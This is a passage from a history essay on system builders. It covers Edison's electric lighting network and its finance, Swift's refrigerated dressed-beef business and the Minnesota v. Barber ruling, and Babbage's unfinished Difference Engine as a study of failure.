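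*Edison, His Life and Inventions*, the 1910 biography that his friends Dyer and Martin wrote with his help, describes models Edison used to demonstrate the difference between the tree and feeder layouts. According to *Thomas Alva Edison*, a reprint of the book, the first district needed 803,250 pounds of copper with the tree layout and 128,739 pounds with feeders. Feeders cut the cost of copper from $23.24 to $3.72 a lamp.

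His last big saving was the three-wire system. He connected two 110-volt dynamos end to end and ran a wire from each outer end and a third from the point where they joined. Each lamp sat between the middle wire and an outer one, so it received 110 volts, while the voltage between the two outer wires was 220. If both sides had the same number of lamps, the current passed through a lamp on each side, and half as much current delivered the same power. By the I² rule, each wire could then have a quarter of its old cross-section. Three quarter-size wires in place of two full-size ones use three eighths of the copper, a saving of 62.5 per cent, which matches Martin's figure. Sciensity (2013), another reprint of the 1910 biography, gives the remaining copper as one third. That is about right if the middle wire is thinner, since it carries only the difference between the currents on the two sides.

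| Layout | Copper for the same lamps and losses |
|---|---|
| Two-wire tree | 100 |
| Two wires with feeders and mains | 16 |
| Three wires with feeders and mains | 6 |

Edison also needed a more efficient dynamo. Many electricians believed that a dynamo's internal resistance, r, should equal the resistance of the circuit it fed, R. This draws the most power from a given machine, but it wastes fuel. The share of the energy that reaches the circuit is R/(R + r), which is only half when the two resistances are equal. Edison made r small and reported that 90 per cent of the energy came out as current he could sell.

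### Who paid for the patents and who paid for the factories

Edison's lawyer, Grosvenor Lowrey, negotiated the funding. In October 1878 he and a group of financiers formed the Edison Electric Light Company, which paid for the experiments in return for the patents. The investors held most of the shares. The company's founders included the president of Western Union and a partner in Drexel, Morgan & Co., J. P. Morgan's bank. Another founder, Hamilton Twombly, represented his father-in-law, William Vanderbilt, a heavy investor in gas. The Thomas A. Edison Papers put the company's research spending at $130,000 over two and a half years.

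In December 1880 some of the same people set up a second company, the Edison Electric Illuminating Company of New York, with $1 million of capital to build and run a power station in the city. But neither company would pay for the workshops needed to make the equipment. Edison recalled that when he asked for the money, the investors were "Wall Street sorry" that they could not provide it. He said he pawned his future and founded the shops with a few associates.

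| Firm | Started | What it made or did |
|---|---|---|
| Edison Lamp Company | Summer 1880, as the Edison Lamp Works | Lamps |
| Edison Machine Works | March 1881 | Dynamos and large motors |
| Electric Tube Company | March 1881 | Underground conductors |
| Bergmann & Company | April 1881 | Sockets, fixtures and other fittings |
| Edison Company for Isolated Lighting | November 1881 | Stand-alone plants for single buildings |
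| Central Station Construction Department | May 1883 | Whole stations for towns |

Edison's partners in the lamp business were Batchelor, the mathematician Francis Upton and the promoter Edward Johnson. Sigmund Bergmann and Johnson owned the fittings firm, and Edison became a co-owner in September 1882. Edison went much further into manufacturing through these works than Boulton and Watt did in the first twenty years of their partnership.

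Edison's factories started production before the network existed. American Heritage's *Pearl Street Main Street* reports that by the summer of 1880 the lamp works had 133 men making a thousand lamps a day, which piled up because nobody could use them. The lamp works had agreed to supply the parent company at 40 cents a lamp. Edison recalled, in an account printed by Dyer and Martin, that each lamp cost about $1.10 to make in the first year, 70 cents in the second and 50 cents in the third, and that his losses rose every year because sales were growing. In the fourth year the cost fell to 37 cents, and he said he earned back everything he had lost. The cost eventually reached 22 cents.

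The last part of the story is doubtful. By Edison's figures, the first three years must have cost him at least $42,000. To recover that in a single year, he would have had to sell about 1.4 million lamps at 3 cents' profit each. The general pattern is more believable. He set a price that made sense only if production grew, then used new machinery to bring the cost below it.

Some historians blame Morgan and the other investors for leaving Edison in this position. Political Capitalism disagrees, noting that the parent company raised its capital from $300,000 in 1878 to $1,080,000 in 1883. The company also showed interest in buying into manufacturing once profits were in prospect, in 1882 for dynamos and 1884 for lamps. In the paper's view, Edison's greatest mistake was keeping the factories too long. Both arguments can be right, because they concern different years. The new capital came from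 1881 onward, when the lamp works had already been running for months. The investors stayed out of manufacturing during its riskiest stage, and by the time they were willing to take over the factories, Edison did not want to give them up.

### Permission to dig, people to wire and customers to pay

Edison insisted on putting his wires underground, like gas pipes, so he needed the city's consent to dig up the streets. Gas companies had influence with New York's aldermen. Edison invited the aldermen to see his lights, and after a two-hour tour he gave them dinner with plenty of champagne. The city considered taxing him $1,000 per mile of tubes and 3 per cent of his receipts, neither of which the gas companies paid, but the franchise he received in April 1881 included no such charges. The Department of Public Works then required him to pay for its inspectors. He had feared their demands, but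 they did little except come on Saturdays to collect their wages.

Permission was harder to get in Britain. Edward Johnson opened a demonstration station for a thousand lamps on Holborn Viaduct in London in January 1882, eight months before the New York station opened. Martin, who was hardly neutral, thinks it could have grown into a public utility if Parliament had not passed the Electric Lighting Act that year. He says the Act held back British stations for many years.

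There were also no electricians who had wired a building for light and power, though some men had fitted burglar alarms or telephones. Edison opened a night school at his Fifth Avenue offices, where the engineer Charles Clarke taught beginners, according to the historian Mary Ann Hellrigel in IEEE-USA InSight. Fearing bad workmanship, Edison also wrote a wiring manual in 1882. He had reason to worry, because at Vanderbilt's new house two wires touched the metallic thread in a silk wall covering and set it alight. When Mrs Vanderbilt then learned there was a boiler in the cellar, she refused to live above it, so Edison's men had to remove the whole plant.

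Fuses limited the damage from short circuits. A visitor to Edison's laboratory once tried to discredit the system by secretly bridging two supply wires on a display table, but only four lamps went out. In 1882, according to Political Capitalism, Edison let insurers and regulators judge whether his lighting was safe, though he later took a different attitude to his rivals' wiring.

Edison charged for current by the amount used, as gas companies did for gas, so he had to invent a meter. In his meter, the current moved metal from one plate to another by electrolysis, and the amount moved showed how much current had passed. Customers had to trust the meter, and Morgan's office kept its own record of lamp hours for a month to check the bill. NPS History reprints an account in which the meter seemed to overcharge Morgan two months running. Edison came to inspect the wires and fixtures himself.

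While he was preparing all this, mills, mines and hotels were asking for a simpler system, with a small steam engine, a dynamo and lamps for one building. Edison had not planned to sell these plants until the central stations were ready, but they needed no franchise or street cables, and they gave his factories customers. The steamship *Columbia* carried one in 1880, and 330 were in operation by May 1883. The parent company liked this trade because a plant brought in money at little risk and with no long-term responsibility.

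### Pearl Street, 1882 to 1884

Edison chose the financial district for his first station because newspapers and investors would see it there. His canvassers had counted about 18,000 gas jets in the district in 1880. He had planned a building 200 feet square, and guessed that two narrow buildings on a run-down street would cost about $10,000 each. The owners wanted $75,000 and $80,000. So he bought a smaller plot and built upwards, using an iron frame strong enough to hold the dynamos above the boilers.

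Crews began digging in September 1881, stopped when the ground froze and resumed in February. They laid roughly 80,000 feet of conductors to reach 946 buildings. The company offered to connect any of them at no charge, and owners would pay for the wiring only if they kept the light. Boulton and Watt had given similar reassurance to mine owners, who paid nothing unless they saved coal.

The Pearl Street station started on 4 September 1882. cultureNOW's *Pearl Street Station* gives it 82 customers and 400 lamps at the opening, while cultureNOW's *Illuminated, Sept 4, 1882* counts 59 customers at the end of that month. The New York Herald reported that some visitors, who knew only the glare of arc lamps, were a little disappointed by the soft light until they remembered that it was for indoors. By the end of December the station had more than 240 customers, with wiring for over 5,000 lamps.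 In the spring of 1884, after the company added two more dynamos, the station could light over 11,000 lamps at once.

The company supplied current free for the first few months and began charging in early 1883. Costs were also much higher than forecast. In January 1882 the Edison Electric Light Co estimated that a station serving a square mile, with 33,000 small lamps, would cost $434,500 and clear $348,200 a year, enough to repay the investment in about fifteen months. The real district covered only about a sixth of a square mile, yet the Thomas A. Edison Papers put the cost of the property, station and cables at about $300,000, and the total, including interest and patent fees, at more than $500,000. In November 1882 the company's engineer expected the total to reach $557,000 and calculated that a lamp cost about 1.3 cents an hour to run (Clarke, in *Report from Charles Lorenzo Clarke*).

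Works in Progress dates the whole lighting venture's first profit to the end of its sixth year, which would be 1884. Edison had priced every part against gas, but Pearl Street was too small and too expensive to be a good advertisement for the system's economics, though it did show that the parts worked together. The station ran until a fire partly destroyed it in January 1890.

### Edison becomes a contractor

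The parent company planned to license local businessmen in other towns, who would raise the money and buy Edison equipment. In October 1882 its managers warned against rushing to sell licences before the New York station had proved itself. This was sensible, but the factories needed orders. In May 1883 Edison started his own Construction Department, paid for it himself and promised, as his secretary Samuel Insull put it, to "drop science" and pursue business.

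Edison's agents formed local lighting companies and looked for investors in each town. In return for a licence, a new company gave up 20 per cent of its shares, made a cash payment of 5 per cent and agreed to buy Edison equipment at 12 per cent above cost. The first station, at Sunbury in Pennsylvania, opened on 4 July 1883 with the first commercial three-wire system. It had capacity for 500 lamps in a town of about 4,000 people and cost an estimated $14,500. Edison's construction department built thirteen stations in just over a year. They cost an estimated $18 to $29 per lamp of capacity, compared with more than $40 at Pearl Street when it had six dynamos. Overhead wires and cheaper land helped reduce costs in the small towns.

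Edison had expected to finish a station in two months, but that was unrealistic. Hellrigel notes that many early stations had problems because builders were saving money and managers had no experience. Still, there were 169 Edison stations by 1888.

Edison gave up the Construction Department in the autumn of 1884. He could get stations built almost anywhere but could not keep paying for them, because they needed so much capital. Carlson (1995), in *The Coordination of Business Organization and Technological Innovation within the Firm*, cites an estimate that an electric utility in the 1880s had to invest $4 to $8 in plant for every dollar of yearly sales.

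### How Edison lost control

In 1884 the parent company's investors offered to merge the factories with the patent company, on terms that the biographer Paul Israel considers mostly good for Edison. Edison and his partners instead fought for enough votes at that October's shareholders' meeting to take over the parent company. The Machine Works moved to Schenectady, New York, in 1886, and Insull ran it with very little capital. In 1887 he complained to Edison that the amount was "decidedly inadequate" for the business they were doing, yet Edison drew cash out of the works each year to support his new laboratory.

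Much of the profit came from a contract that made the Machine Works the only supplier to the Edison utilities, at a 20 per cent margin. Sales reached $2 million in 1887.

In 1889 the railway financier Henry Villard raised more than $2 million from the Deutsche Bank and other German investors, and merged the Edison factories and patent company into Edison General Electric. Edison received over a million dollars in cash and shares, a seat on the board and a contract for half of his laboratory's time. According to *GE's striking beginnings* (2012), he owned less than ten per cent of the new company and seldom went to board meetings. It quotes his later explanation to Villard that he had been under "a desperate strain for 22 years" and wanted the money so that he could get on with technical work.

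So Edison lost control partly by selling it. The bankers took charge when Villard ran into trouble and had to sell shares to Morgan. By then Edison had moved on to sound recording and iron mining.

### Alternating current

Edison's network used direct current, which flows in only one direction. It could supply customers only within a few miles because the copper needed rises with the square of the distance, and the three-wire system had already achieved most of the copper savings possible at a voltage the lamps could withstand. In Hughes's terms, distance was now the reverse salient.

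The solution was to send the power at high voltage and lower the voltage near the customer. For the same power and losses, ten times the voltage needs a hundredth of the copper. A transformer, a pair of coils with no moving parts, can change the voltage easily, but it works only with a changing current, such as alternating current. European engineers built the first practical transformers. George Westinghouse, who had become rich from railway brakes, licensed their work, and by 1887 his company was competing hard with Edison's.

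Edison had reasonable objections to alternating current. His companies argued that it saved closer to 50 per cent of the copper than the 90 per cent Westinghouse advertised, that transformers cost money and wasted power, and that alternating current could not drive a good motor. Wise calls the contest of the 1880s "essentially a draw", with direct current better for dense cities and alternating current better for small towns. But alternating current was becoming more competitive. Nikola Tesla and Galileo Ferraris had each invented an alternating-current motor by 1887, and German and Swiss firms had made such motors practical by 1890.

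Edison's organisation was bad at noticing this. He kept research at his own laboratory, charged the Schenectady works for it, and discouraged Insull from paying for experiments there. The Edison companies took an option on a European transformer patent and never used it. A small effort to develop a transformer in Schenectady in 1888 came too late to matter.

Edison's company answered its rivals with a safety campaign. It published a booklet called *A Warning* about men and horses killed by high voltages. Harold Brown, who electrocuted dogs in public to discredit alternating current, turned out to be on Edison's payroll. New York State adopted the electric chair and in 1890 used a Westinghouse generator for the first execution. Insull lobbied state legislators to restrict alternating current, so Edison, who had needed politicians' permission to work in the streets a few years earlier, was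 now asking them to keep a competitor out. The campaign worked for a while at most, and by 1891 Edison's own company was developing alternating current.

### Thomson-Houston organises differently

Thomson-Houston, the company that eventually prevailed, began as a struggling maker of arc lamps. A group of shoe manufacturers in Lynn, Massachusetts, bought it in the early 1880s and renamed it after its inventors. Charles Coffin, a shoe merchant, ran the company, and Elihu Thomson did the inventing. Coffin bought other firms to fill gaps in the product range.

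Coffin left the stations to local owners, as Edison's licensing plan did, but he built a much stronger sales organisation. Carlson describes salesmen who helped a town's businessmen find investors, get a franchise from the council and set up the company. An engineer from the factory then installed the machinery. The number of companies using Thomson-Houston arc lights rose from 31 in 1884 to 587 in 1890, and many of them later bought the firm's incandescent lamps, motors and alternating-current equipment. The Lynn factory grew from 45 workers to about 3,500.

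Thomson-Houston also seemed to have a better answer to the shortage of capital. It took part of its payment from utilities in bonds, bundled the bonds into trusts and sold shares in the trusts to investors, which raised $2.6 million. Between 1888 and 1891 the company spent about $4 million buying eight competitors. It wanted their patents, customers and inventors, and closed most of their factories.

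In 1892 Twombly, the financier who had represented Vanderbilt in 1878, negotiated a merger of Thomson-Houston with Edison General Electric. Historians disagree about the reason. A lawyer who took part said the firms merged because each held patents the other needed. Wise answers that they could have shared patents without merging, and thinks the bankers mainly wanted to stop prices from falling. Coffin had persuaded Morgan that Thomson-Houston was the better-managed firm. Thomson-Houston people took six of the seven top posts in the new company, which dropped Edison's name and became General Electric.

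The depression of 1893 was the first test of Coffin's reputation for management, and it damaged that reputation. Thomson-Houston had guaranteed many of the bonds it sold, and the utilities could not pay. General Electric had about $10 million of debts and $1.3 million in cash, and its shares fell from $120 to $31.25. Morgan arranged a rescue loan. A Thomson-Houston executive later admitted that the company had been saved by the local utility securities that Edison's side had accepted years before as payment for licences.

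## Gustavus Swift and refrigerated beef

Gustavus Swift had been a wholesale butcher in New England, and in 1875 he began buying cattle in Chicago to send east. He came to think he should kill them in Chicago and ship only the meat. Unlike Edison, whose workshops had to make much of what he needed, Swift needed railways and meat dealers, which America already had in plenty. But most of the people who ran them stood to lose from his plan. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Swift & Co*, his company was taking in $200 million a year by the time he died in 1903.

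### Freight on bones and hides

Fresh beef spoils, so before the railways most American cattle travelled no more than twenty miles to market. In 1870 the beef-packing industry had only 36 establishments and 435 workers, according to Fields (2003) in *Communications, innovation, and territory*. Railways could carry live cattle from the West to local butchers in eastern cities, but shippers paid freight on the whole animal, about 60 per cent of which was inedible. The cattle also needed food and water on the way, lost weight and sometimes died.

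Let f be the freight rate for live cattle and g the rate for dressed beef (the meat left after slaughter and trimming), both per 100 pounds. If people eat a share s of the animal, each 100 pounds of beef costs f/s to ship alive and g to ship dressed. Dressed beef is therefore cheaper to ship as long as

g < f/s

Suppose live cattle and dressed beef both ship at a hypothetical 40 cents per 100 pounds. If the edible share s is 0.4, the freight on 100 pounds of beef is $1.00 if the animal travels alive and 40 cents if only the beef is shipped. Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, puts the edible share nearer half, which would reduce the saving from 60 cents to 40. Fields gives Swift's actual cost advantage in New York and Boston as up to 75 cents per 100 pounds, or roughly 7 to 10 per cent.

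Slaughtering in one place also made the waste worth processing. Small-town butchers commonly threw it into the nearest river, but a big Chicago plant had enough to process and sell, and Swift set up a fertiliser works to use it.

None of this was useful unless the meat arrived cold. Swift tried sending beef in boxcars with the doors off, which worked only in winter.

### The engineer's car

Other people had already built refrigerator cars. *Refrigerated Trucks and Railway Cars* describes how a Detroit packer named Hammond hung meat on racks above ice and salt, until the high loads derailed the cars. By 1872 Hammond was shipping beef to Boston in a different car, but crews had to refill the ice every day, and the ice discoloured any meat it touched.

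Swift hired Andrew Chase, a Boston engineer with experience of cold stores, who took about a year to design a better refrigerated rail car, according to Classic Chicago Magazine's *SWIFT*. Chase put the ice in a compartment at the top, so that cold air sank over the meat without the ice touching it. Loaders packed the beef tightly near the floor, which kept the car stable. Swift paid for the invention but did not make it himself. He could probably have found a usable design elsewhere if Chase had failed, because Joel Tiffany of Chicago had patented a successful car in 1877.

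Swift ordered ten cars in 1878 and arranged for crews to refill them with ice along the way, according to *Refrigerated Railroad Cars* (Smith, 2004). *The Refrigerator Car and the Growth of the American Dressed Beef Industry* (Kujovich, 1970) dates the start of year-round shipments to that autumn.

### Railways that preferred live cattle

Live cattle had been the railways' most profitable eastbound freight since the late 1850s. The main lines had invested in cattle cars and stockyards, and a switch to dressed beef would cut the weight they hauled by half or more. They declined to supply refrigerator cars, so Swift had to own his fleet. A December 1886 newspaper report in Papers Past put it at 900 cars, and *Food products* later put it at more than 6,000.

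Swift still needed a railway to pull his refrigerated cars. The Grand Trunk ran to New England through Canada, a longer route than its rivals', and it carried few live cattle, so it had little cattle business to protect. In 1886 its president congratulated shareholders on their hold over "one of the most expanding and lucrative classes of traffic". The railways would not build icing stations either. Swift's son Louis, quoted in Every Goddamn Day (2019), recalled that the firm bought the rights to harvest ice and built the stations itself.

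Swift owned his cars and ice, but he did not control the price of haulage. The American lines tried to fix rates through a pool, which gave each line an agreed share of the traffic so that none would gain by cutting prices. They could wipe out Swift's advantage by raising g to f/s, which in the example above means charging $1.00 for dressed beef instead of 40 cents. In 1883 the pool's commissioner, Albert Fink, proposed a rate of this sort to equalize the total costs of shippers of live cattle and dressed beef. An award of October 1884 used a related principle. It compared what equal lots of Chicago cattle would fetch in New York, one arriving alive and the other as beef, and set each rate according to the value of the service.

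The pool had trouble holding together because any railway that undercut the others could win traffic from them. Kujovich argues that the packers exploited this competition to expand across the country. Rate wars broke out in 1881 and again in 1888, when the Grand Trunk's president complained that Swift and his rival Philip Armour were trying to set the railways against each other. The high rates may have slowed the trade in dressed beef, but the share of Chicago's outgoing cattle shipped in that form rose from 39 per cent in 1880 to 75 per cent in 1887.

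### Butchers as partners and as enemies

In the East, somebody had to keep the beef cold and sell it to shops. Swift began in two Massachusetts towns, Clinton and Fall River, where he had relatives and a close friend in the trade. He then bought minority stakes in other New England wholesalers' firms, so that the wholesalers would share in the profits of dressed beef and have less reason to fight it.

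Swift's offer to wholesalers came with a threat. When Lowe & Sons, the leading wholesaler in Fitchburg, Massachusetts, would not handle his meat, Swift opened a branch there in 1880, undercut Lowe until he gave in, and then hired him to run it. Boulton and Edison had won over doubtful customers by letting them try the product at little risk. Swift, however, was dealing with people whose old trade he meant to end whether or not they joined him. An AI could face the same hostility if it needed help from people whose work it threatened.

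Swift cared more about winning customers than about his initial prices. Newman concedes that the Chicago packers sold some beef below cost and made up the loss on by-products, but denies that they did it to ruin competitors. Fresh meat loses value every day, so a seller may have to take what he can get, but local butchers would have had much the same trouble matching the price whatever the motive.

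Where wholesalers would not cooperate, Swift built branch houses, which were refrigerated warehouses with their own sales staff. In February 1888, *Chicago Meat At Cincinnati* in the Ann Arbor Argus reported that Cincinnati's butchers were upset because Swift had leased a large warehouse and run a railway track into it, and beef would arrive every morning. The table uses Fields's figures, which come mostly from company records and a federal investigation.

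| Year | Swift's branch houses | Four main rivals' branch houses | Chicago cattle shipped as dressed beef |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1878 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 1880 | 12 | 0 | 39% |
| 1884 | 43 | 2 | 64% |
| 1888 | 67 (estimate) | 22 | – |
| 1895 | 138 | 245 | – |
| 1899 | 189 | 328 | – |

Swift had almost no competition in this method of selling for about six years. Armour entered the trade with money from a pork speculation and an existing network for preserved meat, and by 1895 Swift's rivals together had far more branches than he did. New England switched to dressed beef fastest. By 1884 it was taking more than three quarters of the dressed beef sent east, and shipments of live cattle to the region had almost stopped.

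The butchers formed a national association at a meeting in St Louis, which Center for Economic Liberty (2012) dates to May 1886 and Every Goddamn Day dates to a year later. Some shops hung up signs promising that they sold no Chicago dressed meat. According to Willamette University's summary of the historian Alfred Chandler's work, butchers also warned customers against "meat killed more than a thousand miles away and many weeks earlier". Swift responded with heavy advertising. He also urged butchers to display their meat, which most had not done, so that customers would come to prefer some cuts and pay more for them.

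### Inspection laws and Minnesota v. Barber

The butchers had more success with state legislatures. In 1889, by Newman's count, they lobbied twenty legislatures to require inspection of animals before slaughter. Minnesota's law, approved that April, made it a crime to sell fresh meat unless a local inspector had passed the live animal within 24 hours before slaughter. The law did not mention other states, but fresh meat from a steer slaughtered in Chicago could be sold in Minnesota only if the steer had been inspected there and returned to Chicago for slaughter within a day. Indiana's law required inspection within the county and exempted cured meat and animals that farmers had raised and killed themselves.

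Virginia instead charged an inspection fee of one cent a pound on fresh meat from animals killed 100 miles or more from the place of sale, according to *In re Rebman* (Circuit Court, E. D. Virginia). That is $1.00 per 100 pounds, more than the 75-cent advantage that Fields gives for dressed beef.

A Minnesota court sentenced Henry Barber to 30 days in jail for selling a hundred pounds of beef from an animal killed in Illinois. A federal court released him, and the state appealed. The state's lawyer told the Supreme Court that a "powerful combine" was challenging the sovereignty of the states. On 19 May 1890, in *Minnesota v. Barber*, Justice Harlan held that the law Barber was convicted under violated the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states.

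Harlan judged the law by its practical effect, which was to keep out all fresh meat from other states, however healthy, and did not accuse the legislators of bad faith. Minnesota argued that only an inspection of the live animal could reveal disease. Harlan doubted that people generally agreed, and added that if every state passed such a law, interstate trade in fresh meat would end. Minnesota also argued that the law treated its own citizens and outsiders alike, but Harlan held that this could not excuse a burden on interstate trade. The state also pointed out that Minnesotans could still buy meat elsewhere and bring it home for their own use. Harlan replied that a hotel could then serve its guests uninspected beef, which weakened the claim that the law protected public health.

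The health worry had some basis, even if it was partly a pretext. Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute who generally defends the packers, acknowledges that they sold some infected pork and considered meat from diseased animals fit to eat because cooking reduced the risk. The ruling still let states keep out animals and meat that were actually diseased.

In an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the U.S. Supreme Court also struck down Virginia's fee, calling the law a way to stop distant sellers from competing on equal terms with local dealers. In *State v. Klein*, a prosecution under Indiana's law that reached the Indiana Supreme Court in November 1890, the judges turned to the Minnesota decision.

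Swift can't take sole credit for this. A federal court in Illinois had already rejected the Minnesota law in Swift v. Sutphin, but Newman credits Armour's company with the legal challenge. The packers also relied on the commerce clause, which was already a century old and let them appeal to a higher authority when state governments refused permission. Edison could not do the same against Britain's Electric Lighting Act, because Parliament had passed it and no authority in Britain was higher.

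Congress passed a federal meat inspection law in 1891. It put new duties on the packers, but Fields thinks it also secured the national market they had built.

### Why Swift owned so much

In *The Visible Hand* (1977), Chandler argued that managers in large companies had taken over much of the coordination that markets used to provide. Swift is one of his examples, and Fields cites the book in calling Swift's company the first vertically integrated meat packer. According to Willamette University's summary of Chandler's earlier work, refrigerated cars needed cold stores at their destinations, the stores needed salesmen, and the salesmen needed customers who trusted the meat. Growing sales then called for more slaughterhouses.

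By 1903 Swift had seven slaughterhouses that together killed about 4,500 cattle a day. Branch salesmen collected orders from retail butchers and telegraphed them to Chicago. Head office added them up, told its buyers at the stockyards how many cattle to get, and divided the work among the plants. Workers cutting up a carcass already knew where each side was going, which mattered because the beef could not wait in a warehouse for a buyer. The system also spread the cost of the branches, since a cold store costs nearly as much to run half empty as full.

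Teece explains ownership by arguing that specialised assets make contracts risky, and refrigerator cars and cold stores were certainly specialised. The economist Richard Langlois thinks dependence on such assets is neither necessary nor sufficient for a firm to integrate. In *Real Time* (2019) he points to the costs of persuading, teaching and negotiating with outsiders when a new system requires everyone to change at once, or "the costs of not having the capabilities you need when you need them". On this view, a firm integrates because getting outsiders to change would take too long or cost too much.

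Langlois's explanation fits some of the wholesalers, who might have sold Swift's beef if they had believed in it sooner. It fits the railways, the obvious suppliers of the cars, less well. They understood his plan, but it was bad for their cattle business, so explaining it further would not have helped, and Swift had to own the cars himself.

Swift relied on other companies' railways to pull his cars and on the public telegraph. By 1880 the country had about 93,000 miles of railway, and its fast-growing cities gave him customers close together. He bought cattle at the stockyards instead of raising them, because the yards already supplied animals at acceptable prices. Large packers held considerable shares in the companies that ran the yards, so this market was not wholly independent of them.

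The chain of cold storage from the slaughterhouse to the butcher's shop was new, and so was the daily matching of orders to cattle. Fields's later book, *Territories of Profit*, compares this system with Dell Computer's use of the internet to build computers to order a century later. Dell controlled its suppliers closely without owning them, so a firm with willing suppliers could coordinate a system like this without vertical integration.

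### The Beef Trust

By 1890 the leading Chicago packers slaughtered 89 per cent of the city's cattle. Newman reports that retail meat prices fell by 6 to 8 per cent a year between 1883 and 1889, while consumer prices in general fell by 1.4 per cent. Meat became about a third cheaper over those six years. This helped shoppers, but ranchers suspected the packers of acting together to pay less for cattle, and butchers were losing their businesses.

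Nine days after the Barber ruling, McCormick warned the butchers' association at its convention that the combines threatened "to enslave a people" (*An Address Delivered Before the Annual Convention Butchers' National Protective Ass'n*). Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act the same year. Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, traces both that law and the 1891 inspection law partly to farmers' and displaced slaughterhouses' fear of the Chicago packers. Swift's success had helped create a new kind of opposition, which he could not defeat by appealing to Congress's power over trade.

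The packers tried to fix prices, but Newman argues that their agreements failed because members cheated and new firms entered. Newman notes that the number of American slaughtering and packing establishments rose from 872 in 1879 to 1,367 in 1889. That count covers the country's whole meat trade, so it is weak evidence of competition in dressed beef, which four firms dominated by 1890, according to the University of Pennsylvania.

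In 1902 Swift, Armour and Morris, another large packer, formed a holding company that bought smaller firms and came to control about a tenth of American meat production, according to Encyclopedia of Chicago's *National Packing Co*. Pressure from federal regulators forced it to dissolve in 1912, which left the industry organised much as it had been ten years earlier. The Federal Trade Commission later accused the five largest packers of an illegal combination. Swift & Company published a reply denying any agreement with other packers on livestock or meat prices. The packers eventually accepted a court decree limiting their business, and in 1932 the Supreme Court ordered them to comply with it.

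## Builders whose systems failed: Babbage, Edison's iron mill and Better Place

Watt, Edison and Swift are famous because their systems worked, which makes them poor evidence of how often system building works. Histories tend to leave out people who raise money, set up workshops and fail anyway. A Works in Progress essay praising Edison as a builder of whole systems quotes his promise to his secretary to do something "so much bigger" that people would forget he had ever worked on electricity. The essay leaves out the failed iron-ore mill that came next, which cost nearly $3 million. Invention & Technology's *Thomas Edison, Failure* notes that most of his early biographers also paid the mill little attention, perhaps because the public did not want to hear that Edison had failed.

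Leaving out failures can make a common habit look like a cause of success. Suppose nine in ten successful builders made their own machinery. That would be worth copying if few of the failed builders had done so, but if nine in ten of them had too, it made no difference. Borup (2014), in *Electric mobility case study for Denmark*, studied the bankrupt car-charging company Better Place for much this reason, and notes that many people had regarded it as a winner for years.

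Good counts of failures are rare. Maital (2017), in *The rise and fall of Shai Agassi's electric car start-up*, cites an Israeli count in which only 139 of more than 5,400 start-ups founded after 1994, about 2.5 per cent, qualified as successful. Even that count leaves out companies that had closed by 2014.

The three failures in this section are not a fair sample either. Historians and journalists wrote about them because they involved a famous inventor or a lot of money. They show some of the ways builders fail, but not how often builders fail.

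### Babbage and the Difference Engine

In the early nineteenth century people worked out mathematical tables by hand, and they made mistakes. In 1821 the English mathematician Charles Babbage conceived a machine that would calculate tables and print them automatically. He called it the Difference Engine, after the method of finite differences that human calculators already used. For the formula x² + x + 41, the method goes like this:

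| x | Value | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | – | – |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |

Each first difference is the gap between one value and the next, and each second difference is the gap between consecutive first differences, which here is always 2. The next value comes from adding 2 to 8 to make 10, then adding 10 to 61 to make 71. A formula whose highest power is xⁿ needs only n additions, and no multiplication, for each new value. Such a formula can also approximate a logarithm or a sine over a short stretch of a table. Babbage could therefore build his machine from one adding mechanism, repeated many times. The full design called for roughly 25,000 parts and stood eight feet high.

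The British government paid for the work. In the mid-1820s Babbage hired Joseph Clement, a toolmaker and first-rate draughtsman who had worked for the engineer Joseph Bramah. According to Computer History Museum's *Joseph Clement*, Babbage sketched the mechanisms and Clement made them, often devising special tools, and nobody can now tell how much of the detailed design was Babbage's and how much was Clement's. Another article, also titled *Joseph Clement*, disputes accounts that treat him as an ordinary machinist who let Babbage down, because Babbage left much of the design to him.

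In 1832 Clement delivered a working section of about 2,000 parts, which the Science Museum describes as part of the first successful automatic calculator. The museum estimates that the section was a seventh of the complete engine, but by number of parts it was closer to a twelfth.

Babbage wanted to move the work from Clement's premises in Lambeth to a fireproof workshop beside his own house. The two men quarrelled over how much to pay Clement for moving. In 1833 Clement stopped work and fired his workmen, according to *Automatic Computation*, and it never resumed. Babbage had the designs and a paying customer, but the trained men and special tools were in Clement's workshop.

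Babbage designed a different machine, the Analytical Engine, instead of finding a new engineer. It would do many kinds of calculation, whereas the Difference Engine could only produce tables. The new idea was far more interesting, but it left ministers with an unfinished Difference Engine and an inventor who was now focused on another machine.

The question went unresolved for nine years, until Sir Robert Peel's government asked two astronomers whether the engine was worth finishing. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, thought it humbug and a waste of public money. Finishing it might cost a further £16,000, about as much as the government had already spent. Sir John Herschel was more cautious than Airy and thought ministers should weigh that cost against the benefits. The Cabinet abandoned the engine in 1842. *Analysis of Expenditure on Difference Engine No. 1* defends Peel against the usual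 charge of acting rashly, since the previous government had not consulted either man.

Between 1847 and 1849 Babbage drew up a simpler and better machine, Difference Engine No. 2. He never built it.

### Two engines that other people finished

The first difference engine to go on sale came from Sweden. In 1834 the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a long article on Babbage's project in the *Edinburgh Review*, and it inspired Georg Scheutz, a Stockholm printer, to build an engine with his son Edvard. Their machine, finished in 1853, was smaller and less finely made than Babbage's, but it calculated and printed tables. An observatory in Albany, New York, bought it, and the British General Register Office ordered a copy to work out life tables.

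The Scheutzes found hardly any other customers. Their machine suggests that Babbage could have managed with rougher parts than Clement made for him. Their weak sales suggest that Airy, though he was rude about the engine, was not far wrong about the demand for it.

The second came from the Science Museum in London, which in 1985 set out to build Difference Engine No. 2 for the bicentenary of Babbage's birth. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* says the Science Museum wanted to know whether Babbage could have built the engine and whether it would have worked. His twenty large drawings did not specify tolerances, materials or manufacturing methods, so the team had to choose them. They used modern machine techniques, but kept to materials available in the nineteenth century and tolerances that workshops could reach in Babbage's day.

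The project took five years and cost £750,000, two thirds of it from computer companies, according to Tech Monitor. The Science Museum Group says the main part was completed in June 1991 and the printer in 2002. The engine worked, and the museum concluded that politics and money, not Victorian technology, had stopped Babbage.

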